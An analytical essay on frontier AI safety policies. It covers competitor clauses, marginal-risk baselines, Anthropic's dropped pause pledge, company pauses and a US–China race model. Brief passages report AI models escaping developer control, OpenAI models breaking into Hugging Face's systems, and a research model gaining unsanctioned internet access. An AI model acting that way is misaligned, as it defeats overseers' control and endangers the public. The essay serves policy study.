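Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then acknowledge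 the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI has to judge that the added risk is small before it relaxes its safety requirements, whereas Anthropic's clause assumed it would be. Anthropic could also have relaxed its requirements before its rival had a dangerous model, and it did not promise to stay safer than the rival. But only Anthropic promised to seek regulation, which could have lowered the risk from every developer.

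Google DeepMind argued instead that the "social value" of some safeguards "is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". For example, if two companies have equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, a thief will steal from that one. Google DeepMind therefore said it might accept weaker security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

That reasoning is sound, but it supports coordination at least as much as it supports relaxing safeguards. Suppose strong security costs each of two companies 2 units and prevents 10 units of harm, but only if both adopt it. Adopting it is worthwhile for either company if the other is more than 20% likely to do the same. A company raises that chance by announcing that it will go first and lowers it by announcing that it will wait. An early 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework warned that the company's adoption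 of the protocols might depend on what others did. Google DeepMind removed that line in September 2025.

Meta makes this comparison part of its thresholds for danger, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model counts as critical only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test that courts found inadequate in cases involving two fires or two shooters. If Meta and a rival each release a model that could help terrorists make the same weapon, the attack could happen with only one of the models, so neither counts as critical. Read literally, the test also excludes a model that raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 60%, because the attack might have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

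Microsoft and Amazon said less. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and tools such as internet search, which might or might not include other AI models.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer contains its competitor clause. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's clause may not last much longer. Axios reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and in late September OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework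 for its new practices. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, has no competitor clause but leaves the older framework in use.

Google DeepMind and Meta may also have changed their wording since GovAI recorded it in October 2025. Companies often revise their safety policies, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

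### The case for matching

If attackers can already get the same help from another model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm. They still take money and time that the company could spend on safety work that does more good. OpenAI used the same marginal-risk reasoning when it decided to release the weights of gpt-oss.

Safety measures can take a lot of computing and time. In August 2026 OpenAI began monitoring its models more closely during training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. With the same computing, a rival that skipped it could run six such jobs for every five of OpenAI's. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It did not make any of these steps conditional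 on what its competitors were doing, which shows that a company whose policy lets it match a weaker competitor will sometimes act without waiting for others.

Anthropic's 2026 policy argues more broadly that if careful developers stop to improve their safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The careful developers will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence how the technology develops. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

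Strict safeguards can also help a company compete. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety may attract customers and talented staff, and that good safeguards will make it easier to comply with later laws. They also expect a strong safety record to limit the damage an accident does to a company's reputation. How much these advantages offset the costs is uncertain and probably depends on whether the company sells to, for example, hospitals or hobbyists.

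A company under pressure might weaken its safeguards even without a public clause allowing it. With the clause, OpenAI has at least promised to announce such a change and give evidence for it. But competitors also learn in advance that OpenAI may not maintain its safeguards alone. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published the framework.

### Three things a company must establish

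Williams and colleagues divide the companies' claim into three parts. A company must show that the competitor's model has passed a threshold of dangerous capability, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. They found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would show these things.

Companies have trouble with the first part even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not yet tell from its tests whether the model needed them. A company knows even less about a competitor's model. It may have to rely on announcements and technical reports, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or use tests that aren't comparable.

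Safeguards are also hard for outsiders to judge. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and testing a model's behavior won't reveal all of the others. Two companies may use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. It could also make the opposite mistakes and keep safeguards that do little good. But competitive pressure gives it a motive to make the first kind of mistake, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out.

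These two checks are much easier when the competitor has published its model's weights. Anyone can then measure what the model can do and test whether its safeguards can be removed, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to reflect this difference. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their security against theft with that of open models, but it is less clear whether they can make the same comparison for other safeguards.

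Judging the third part, that total risk would hardly change, requires assessing the world as well as the two models. OpenAI does not say how large a "meaningful" increase is, and Anthropic never defined "small". Suppose relaxing a safeguard raises the chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people from 10% to 11%. Companies could disagree about whether that increase, which amounts to 50 expected deaths, is trivial.

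### Whether attackers would switch

Williams and colleagues assume the two models are equally capable and list three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk from deliberate misuse to stay the same.

Attackers must know about the weaker model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues call both conditions questionable, though they think switching is usually easy. A terrorist might use a famous chatbot without realizing that a less well-known one would answer questions that the famous one refuses. Switching to an open model may also require expensive hardware or more skill.

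Suppose 100 people want to misuse a popular model and its safeguards stop them all. If 40 of them would find a weaker model and manage to use it instead, the popular model's safeguards protect the public only from the other 60. A company that credited its safeguards with protecting the public from all 100 would exaggerate their value. But if it relaxed them because "the capability is already out there", it would give the capability to 60 people who would otherwise lack it.

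The third condition is that attackers gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely, and cite a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on misusing models in combination. One model might be better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it. The second company's model then adds to the danger even if both models have the same overall score on a test.

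Some attackers can meet these conditions more easily than others. A hostile government's hackers will know which models are available and can afford to run them, so a company's safeguards may do little to stop them once a rival has released an equivalent model. A lone amateur is much less likely to know about the rival's model or be able to run it. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against considering only the most capable attackers therefore applies here too.

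### Why accidents are different

Accidents are a simpler case, because the people they harm aren't looking for the weakest model. Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each month by giving bad health advice, and that strict safeguards reduce this to one in five million. A careless company with 50 million users harms 50 people a month, and a careful company with 200 million harms 40. If the careful company relaxes its safeguards to match, it will harm 200 people a month. The total will rise from 90 to 250, and the harm the careless company was already doing offsets none of that increase.

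The careful company might reply that strict safeguards annoy users and drive them to its rival, where they are less safe. Strict safeguards can cause more harm overall in this way, but only if a great many users leave. Suppose the company relaxed its safeguards to just above the rival's level, so that it harmed 0.9 users in a million compared with the rival's one. It would then harm 180 of its 200 million users. Keeping the strict safeguards would harm more people only if more than 175 million of those users would have gone to the rival.

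Williams and colleagues give similar examples, such as chatbots that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts. The companies' frameworks don't cover harms like these, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have invoked its clause to justify weaker protection against them. The frameworks do cover some catastrophic accidents, in which a model escapes its developer's control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one such model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a second model could double the risk. Several escaped models might also exchange code or make one another's behavior worse, which would more than double the risk.

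The argument for matching is therefore weakest where the harm comes from the company's own model. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers. They also suggest that companies could be held liable for harm from their own models, as several employers were in the asbestos cases.

### Fixed and moving baselines

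Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI baseline* is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used.

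OpenAI's framework uses both a fixed baseline and a changing one. Its threshold for High in biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, however, they take into account the risk from other companies' models. Competitors' releases therefore can't change whether a model counts as High, but they can reduce the safeguards it needs.

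Anthropic's 2026 policy uses a fixed baseline for one biological threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without the 2023 date, "otherwise" could include the latest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and once one of those could replace the specialist, no later model would cross the threshold.

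The two baselines give very different results over time. Suppose that each new model may add up to 5% to the risk from the latest model, and that developers release twenty models in a row, each adding the full 5%:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

Although every developer complied with the rule, the twentieth model's risk is 2.65 times the starting level. The second model's risk was already 10.25% above that fixed baseline.

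A moving baseline also rewards developers for taking smaller steps. A developer that can't raise the risk by 10% in a single release can do it in two. The baseline also moves faster when there are more developers. If five companies each release a model every three months and measure it against the most dangerous model so far, there will be twenty releases a year that could each raise the baseline.

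A fixed baseline would show the increase, but it attributes all the risk accumulated since 2023 to even a harmless copy of an existing model. It can also become hard to use, since fewer people will remember how an attacker would have worked without AI. Defenses change too, so the same model may be less dangerous once companies have fixed their software. A developer that reported risk against both baselines would show how much its release added and how far the total had risen.

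A limit based on a fixed baseline has another problem. If the total may rise by only 5%, the first developer in the example uses up the whole allowance and the other nineteen releases break the rule. Someone then has to decide which developer gets the allowance, and no company can decide that for its competitors. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last step will probably require a government or an agreement among companies.

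European transport regulators use a similar rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. The rule works better for trains than for AI models because new trains mostly replace old ones, so the total risk stays about the same if each new train is no more dangerous than the one it replaces. A new AI model often adds to the models people already use, and open-weight models stay available indefinitely, so the total risk can keep rising even if each model is no more dangerous than the last.

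Safeguards can also weaken at many companies at once. Suppose, on an invented scale, that nine companies have safeguards rated 90 and a tenth releases an equally capable model with safeguards rated 40. If all nine companies' policies include OpenAI's fourth condition, each may lower its safeguards to 41. The condition stops the nine from undercutting one another without end, because none may fall below the tenth, but it lets the tenth set the level for the rest. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and think a single company could start one unless a government intervened. OpenAI's second condition should prevent much of the decline, provided that each company considers how the others will respond when it relaxes its safeguards. A company that assumes the other eight will stay at 90 may judge its own change harmless.

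### Three developers and one catastrophe

A further problem arises even when every company estimates its marginal risk correctly. Suppose that each of several developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and causes the catastrophe. If the first system is safe, it prevents any later one from doing harm. The risk with *n* developers is then

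(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that someone builds it | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

With three developers, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. These figures add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the 89.28-point reduction if all three stopped. No developer's calculation includes the remaining 80.64 points. If two stopped together, the risk would fall by 17.28 points, three times the sum of their separate figures.

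Each of the three developers has correctly calculated the effect of its own departure, but they can't infer much from that about what they could achieve by agreeing to stop. Parfit's two shooters are in the same position. A government that approved each developer separately on the basis of its marginal risk would approve all three and end up with a risk of almost 90%.

With about eight billion people alive, even the individual figure of 2.88% amounts to some 230 million expected deaths. Only immense benefits could justify that contribution, even though a developer can correctly call it marginal.

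If each developer instead had only a 1% chance of building the system, three of them would create a risk of about 2.67%, and the third would add 0.88 points, almost exactly a third of the total. So marginal risk closely approximates a developer's contribution when a catastrophe is unlikely. It understates the contribution most when a catastrophe is nearly certain, which is also when people are most inclined to say that one more developer makes no difference.

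The developers' chances are probably not independent, because they use similar methods. Suppose that the 80% is the chance that current methods can produce such a system, and that every developer will build one if the methods allow it. The risk is then 72% with one, two or three developers, so a developer that leaves while another stays does not reduce it. Correlation therefore strengthens each developer's excuse for continuing, but it also makes it more important that they all stop together.

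Correlated safety failures have a similar effect when each system is a separate danger, as in Williams and colleagues' example of two models that each carry a 1% risk. If the two fail independently, the combined risk is 1.99%. If both companies use the same training method, and their models fail only when that method is flawed, the second model adds no risk and the total stays at 1%. This kind of correlation doesn't change the risk in the three-developer example, because only the first system matters there.

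Developers also respond to one another, so one developer's departure can lower the risk by more than the table shows. If one of the three stops and there is a 10% chance that the other two then stop as well, its departure lowers the risk by 11.52 percentage points, four times the original figure. If competition from a third developer instead makes all of them hurry, so that the chance of misalignment rises from 90% to 95%, its arrival adds 7.84 points instead of 2.88.

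A careful developer has a good reply to all this. Many people who work at AI companies claim to reduce the risk, not merely to add little to it, because they might be first and would be safer than the others. In the example, a third developer that is as likely to be first as the other two lowers the total risk if its own chance of misalignment is below about 81%, compared with 90% for each of the others. At 50%, it would lower the total from 86.4% to about 76%. But this benefit depends on the third developer being safer than its competitors, so a clause that lets it match them would remove the benefit. It also depends on the others not becoming less careful because a third developer has arrived.

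### Matching the more careful competitors

Anthropic's 2026 policy still refers to competitors, but mostly to match the careful ones. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Two further commitments concern models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. While Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for theirs, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

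Anthropic can still cite marginal risk as a reason to go ahead, but it has to disclose more than before. If it judges that the industry as a whole is creating a high absolute risk and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it has to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It also has to describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the explicit consent of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission.

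These rules address several of GovAI's criticisms. Anthropic must state the absolute risk even when its own contribution is small, so readers can see the total that separate calculations leave out. Readers can also check the comparison with competitors, as far as Anthropic's redactions allow. The rules don't make it easier to learn what safeguards a competitor has, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which of its commitments applies.

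The first commitment to delay applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the second only if *all* the competitors with such models have strong safeguards. Neither applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when people are most likely to argue that restraint is useless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it no longer promises to.

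## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained something close to a promise to pause. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) a "public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached it, the company would pause development and deployment.

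The competitor clause made an exception to the promise by letting Anthropic match a less careful rival. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's research blog, that this made all of the company's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, many people took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved some of its earlier commitments into the industry recommendations, including security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights. It says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept all the safeguards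 it was already using.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if competitors were careless. Now it begins with looser requirements and tightens them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its competitors are doing, because the looser requirements then stay in force, whereas the strict ones would have before.

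### Why stopping alone might do harm

A company that says "somebody else will build it anyway" claims that its own pause would change nothing. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The older chemist gave George the same kind of reason for taking the weapons job.

The argument needs three premises:

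1. The other developers carry on as before.
2. The company that pauses loses influence over how AI develops.
3. That influence prevents more harm than the company causes by taking part.

The effect of a lone pause on the risk of catastrophe is then

change in risk = (protection lost with the company's influence) − (risk from its own work) − (risk avoided because others hold back too)

Suppose the company's influence lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, its own work adds 1 point, and nobody else responds to the pause. Stopping then raises the risk by 2 points. If the company's work instead adds 4 points, perhaps because its progress makes rivals hurry, stopping lowers the risk by 1 point. The argument is valid in form, so the dispute is about the size of these three quantities, none of which anyone has measured.

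By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and the old competitor clause would have covered it if it did. So the danger of pausing alone doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the promise instead of waiting to use that clause.

How much influence a company loses depends on how long it stops and what it stops doing. A company that postpones one training run can keep selling its existing models, employing its safety researchers and talking to governments. It can also study other developers' open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. After two years without a new model, it would probably have lost many of its customers and staff. The old policy called for a pause until the safeguards were ready, which might have taken weeks, or years for security against hostile states.

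*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example of the influence he has in mind. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead but still works to some extent for one that isn't. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

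Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses these concessions to argue against him. If Anthropic can influence other companies from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier forward to influence them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic leads others both to race toward superintelligence and to adopt its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he thinks spreading them doesn't make up for encouraging the race. Someone who thinks Anthropic's methods are nearly sufficient could accept the same facts and reach the opposite conclusion.

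Anthropic is also estimating the value of its own influence, and it earns money if the estimate is high. This incentive is a reason to want outside evidence, such as a list of practices that competitors would not have adopted without Anthropic, but it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

### What replaced the promise

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic also has to follow the extra rules on disclosure and on approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

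Under these rules, Anthropic could report that the industry is running an unacceptable risk, argue that stopping alone would not help, and continue development. That would be strange but frank, since readers would at least know that the company considered the risk unacceptable.

The reports are only as informative as their estimates. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the main argument about misaligned models consists of eight claims, many of them expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, it says that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader can't subtract one such phrase from another to find a marginal risk, or tell whether two companies that both write "very unlikely" mean the same probability.

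Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It calls them ambitious but achievable rather than hard commitments, but it will report whether it meets them. By April it had met two, one of which was to start experimental projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers.

The company has revised the policy four times since February:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
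|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for AI-accelerated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the research threshold, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public risk report |

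None of these revisions restored the promise to pause. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still listed version 3.4 as current.

### GovAI's reasons for and against

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause to proceed anyway, which would give it a motive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

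The old policy gave Anthropic another motive to mislead, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought expensive requirements or even a pause. A policy with lighter consequences makes it easier for the company to declare this honestly, but the declaration then has less effect.

Their main argument against the change is that others might not have carried on as before if Anthropic had paused. Because a pause would have been expensive, it would have been "a credible signal" that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted the collective action whose absence Anthropic cites as its reason for not pausing. A company that says the risk is too high but keeps selling its models gives legislators less reason to believe it.

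In the example above, a lone pause raised the risk by 2 points when nobody responded. Suppose binding rules for every developer would lower the risk by 20 points. A 10% chance of bringing about such rules would then offset the harm from the pause, since 0.1 × 20 = 2. Anthropic would have to put the chance below 10% to conclude that pausing did harm overall. If the rules would lower the risk by only 4 points, the chance would have to reach 50% to offset the harm. The argument from signaling is therefore strongest for people who think regulation would work and legislators are close to acting.

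Williams and Freund also worry that some of the many companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their own promises without adding transparency. They add that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, and that most of the new transparency still depends on the company's own account of itself. They think a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had by March. In October, Anthropic's roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

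They suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. It could also have promised a pause of limited length. If the main drawback of stopping is lost influence, a promise to stop for up to three months would limit that loss. The company would still sacrifice enough to show that it was serious, and competitors could plan around the pause. Williams and Freund don't include this option among the three they compare.

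### Crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated research

The policy's remaining delay commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

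Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so the rate has doubled if the factor reaches 81 in a single year.

The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed but AI tools kept it at the old speed, AI would have doubled progress compared with the counterfactual, but the company would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition is reasonable for that purpose, but it would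 not cover a company that had come to depend almost entirely on AI for its research while progress stayed level.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which the company based its decision on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider the threshold met by its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. Five days before the filing, METR had published its own estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

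It is far from clear that this requires Anthropic to delay anything. One commitment applies if the company has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. An announcement based on future models might not mean that one is imminent. Even if it does, clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to find, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The duty to delay also ends when the lead does. If Anthropic were two months ahead and its rivals kept their pace, the commitment could delay it by about two months at most.

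The other commitment, to delay until Anthropic's safeguards match those of careful competitors, applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards. A single competitor that is careless, or so secretive that Anthropic can't assess its safeguards, is enough to keep the commitment from applying. If every company adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to show strong safety first, and none would have to delay.

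Some of Anthropic's duties don't depend on what its competitors do. Its plan for this threshold includes keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for security threats and misconduct, and systematically testing its models' behavior. Anthropic must also publish risk reports on this work and have at least one independent expert review them. The next report is due by February 2027.

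Under the old policy, acceleration on this scale would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards ready, pause, or invoke the competitor clause. Now it leads to more disclosure and safety work, but probably no delay. The lighter consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to announce the threshold early, as one would expect from Williams and Freund's point about incentives.

### The November statement

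On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics led by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", that the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to CAIS's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). CAIS's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accused the company of a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power.

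Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organizers also cited the withdrawal of the promise to pause. They are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but the word "quietly" is harder to defend for this change, because Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in a public post on the day it took effect. The word better describes the company's earlier silence when people mistook a conditional promise for a binding one.

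The statement doesn't address the argument that stopping alone could do harm, and its signatories would probably give different answers. They include Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Some may think a lone pause would influence other companies. Others may think Anthropic's participation does more harm than good, and still others may object mainly to the company's marketing or power. A person can think, without contradiction, that Anthropic should keep developing AI but stop describing itself as the safe choice.

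Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly by early December. Amodei published proposals on November 30, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* as an attempt to address some of the critics' concerns. In them, Amodei also disputed the accusation of racing by denying that Anthropic's strategy is to hurry to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. But his admission that a leading company speeds up the field supports part of that accusation.

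### Companies that stopped for a time

OpenAI has paused twice without waiting for competitors. For two weeks in August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it stopped some *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The second pause, described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

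OpenAI used the second pause to change how it works. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes reduce the danger from OpenAI's own models whether or not anyone else adopts them.

Both pauses disprove the claim that competition prevents any single company from stopping, but they are poor evidence about a longer pause. Eleven days is short compared with a lead of a few months, so OpenAI risked little of its influence by stopping. It was also repairing faults in its own systems, which any company has an interest in doing. However, a company that stopped because nobody yet knew how to control the next generation of models could not say when it would start again.

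Anthropic's own delay is a closer test. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Nolan adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

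Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close. It would use up half of a three-month lead. The decision is consistent with Anthropic's policy, since the company had withdrawn its promise to pause but kept the freedom to do so. But it shows that Anthropic doesn't think pausing alone always does more harm than good. Its argument has to be that a pause becomes harmful after some length of time, and it has not said how long.

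Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though Amodei's announcement contained other news and share prices move for many reasons. If short delays cost a company so little, more companies could afford them. But by Williams and Freund's reasoning, a pause that costs little is a weaker signal of danger.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that doesn't depend on its competitors. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Outsiders can judge this wait more easily than a duty that begins only when every competitor is safe, though it is much shorter than the legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei has suggested for significantly more powerful models. A promise matters most when keeping it is inconvenient. In January Anthropic will decide whether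 its safeguards are good enough to start training, and no published rule obliges it to wait if they aren't.

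## The race between the United States and China

American AI companies could agree to slow down, or Congress could make them, but neither an agreement nor a law would bind companies in China. In the second of his two essays on the pace of AI, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and the first reason he gives is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The argument for racing assumes that China will build powerful AI whatever the United States does, and that whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage. If both assumptions are true, American restraint affects who controls powerful AI but doesn't prevent it from being built. Leading also gives a country the option to slow down later, when the most dangerous work begins, instead of depending on a rival to do so. Someone who accepts this argument can agree with everything critics say about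 the dangers of AI and still want to race.

### How sure an American would have to be

Suppose for now that only the risk of catastrophe matters, and that a catastrophe is equally bad whoever causes it. Suppose also that the risk is 25% if the United States races. If it stops, China builds powerful AI with probability *q*, and the risk is then 30% because China's developers are less careful. If nobody builds it, there is no risk.

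risk if the US races = 25%

risk if the US stops = *q* × 30%

Racing is safer only if *q* is greater than 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or about 83%. An American who is 80% sure that China would carry on alone should prefer to stop, since the risk from stopping is then 24%, compared with 25% from racing.

*q* is the probability that China builds powerful AI after the United States has stopped. People who say that China will build it are usually predicting what it will do while the United States races too, so their estimates are the wrong numbers to use for *q*. China might be 95% likely to build it in a race but only 60% likely to do so alone, because its companies would have no American models to learn from and its government would have less to fear. In that case, stopping would reduce the risk to 18%.

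The threshold also depends on how each country's choice affects the other's care:

| Assumption | Risk if the US races | Risk if China builds alone | Racing is safer if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 30% | 83% |
| China slows down and takes more care when nobody is chasing it | 25% | 26% | 96% |
| Racing makes both countries careless | 28% | 30% | 93% |
| Both of these effects | 28% | 26% | Never |
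| Chinese developers are far less careful than American ones | 25% | 50% | 50% |

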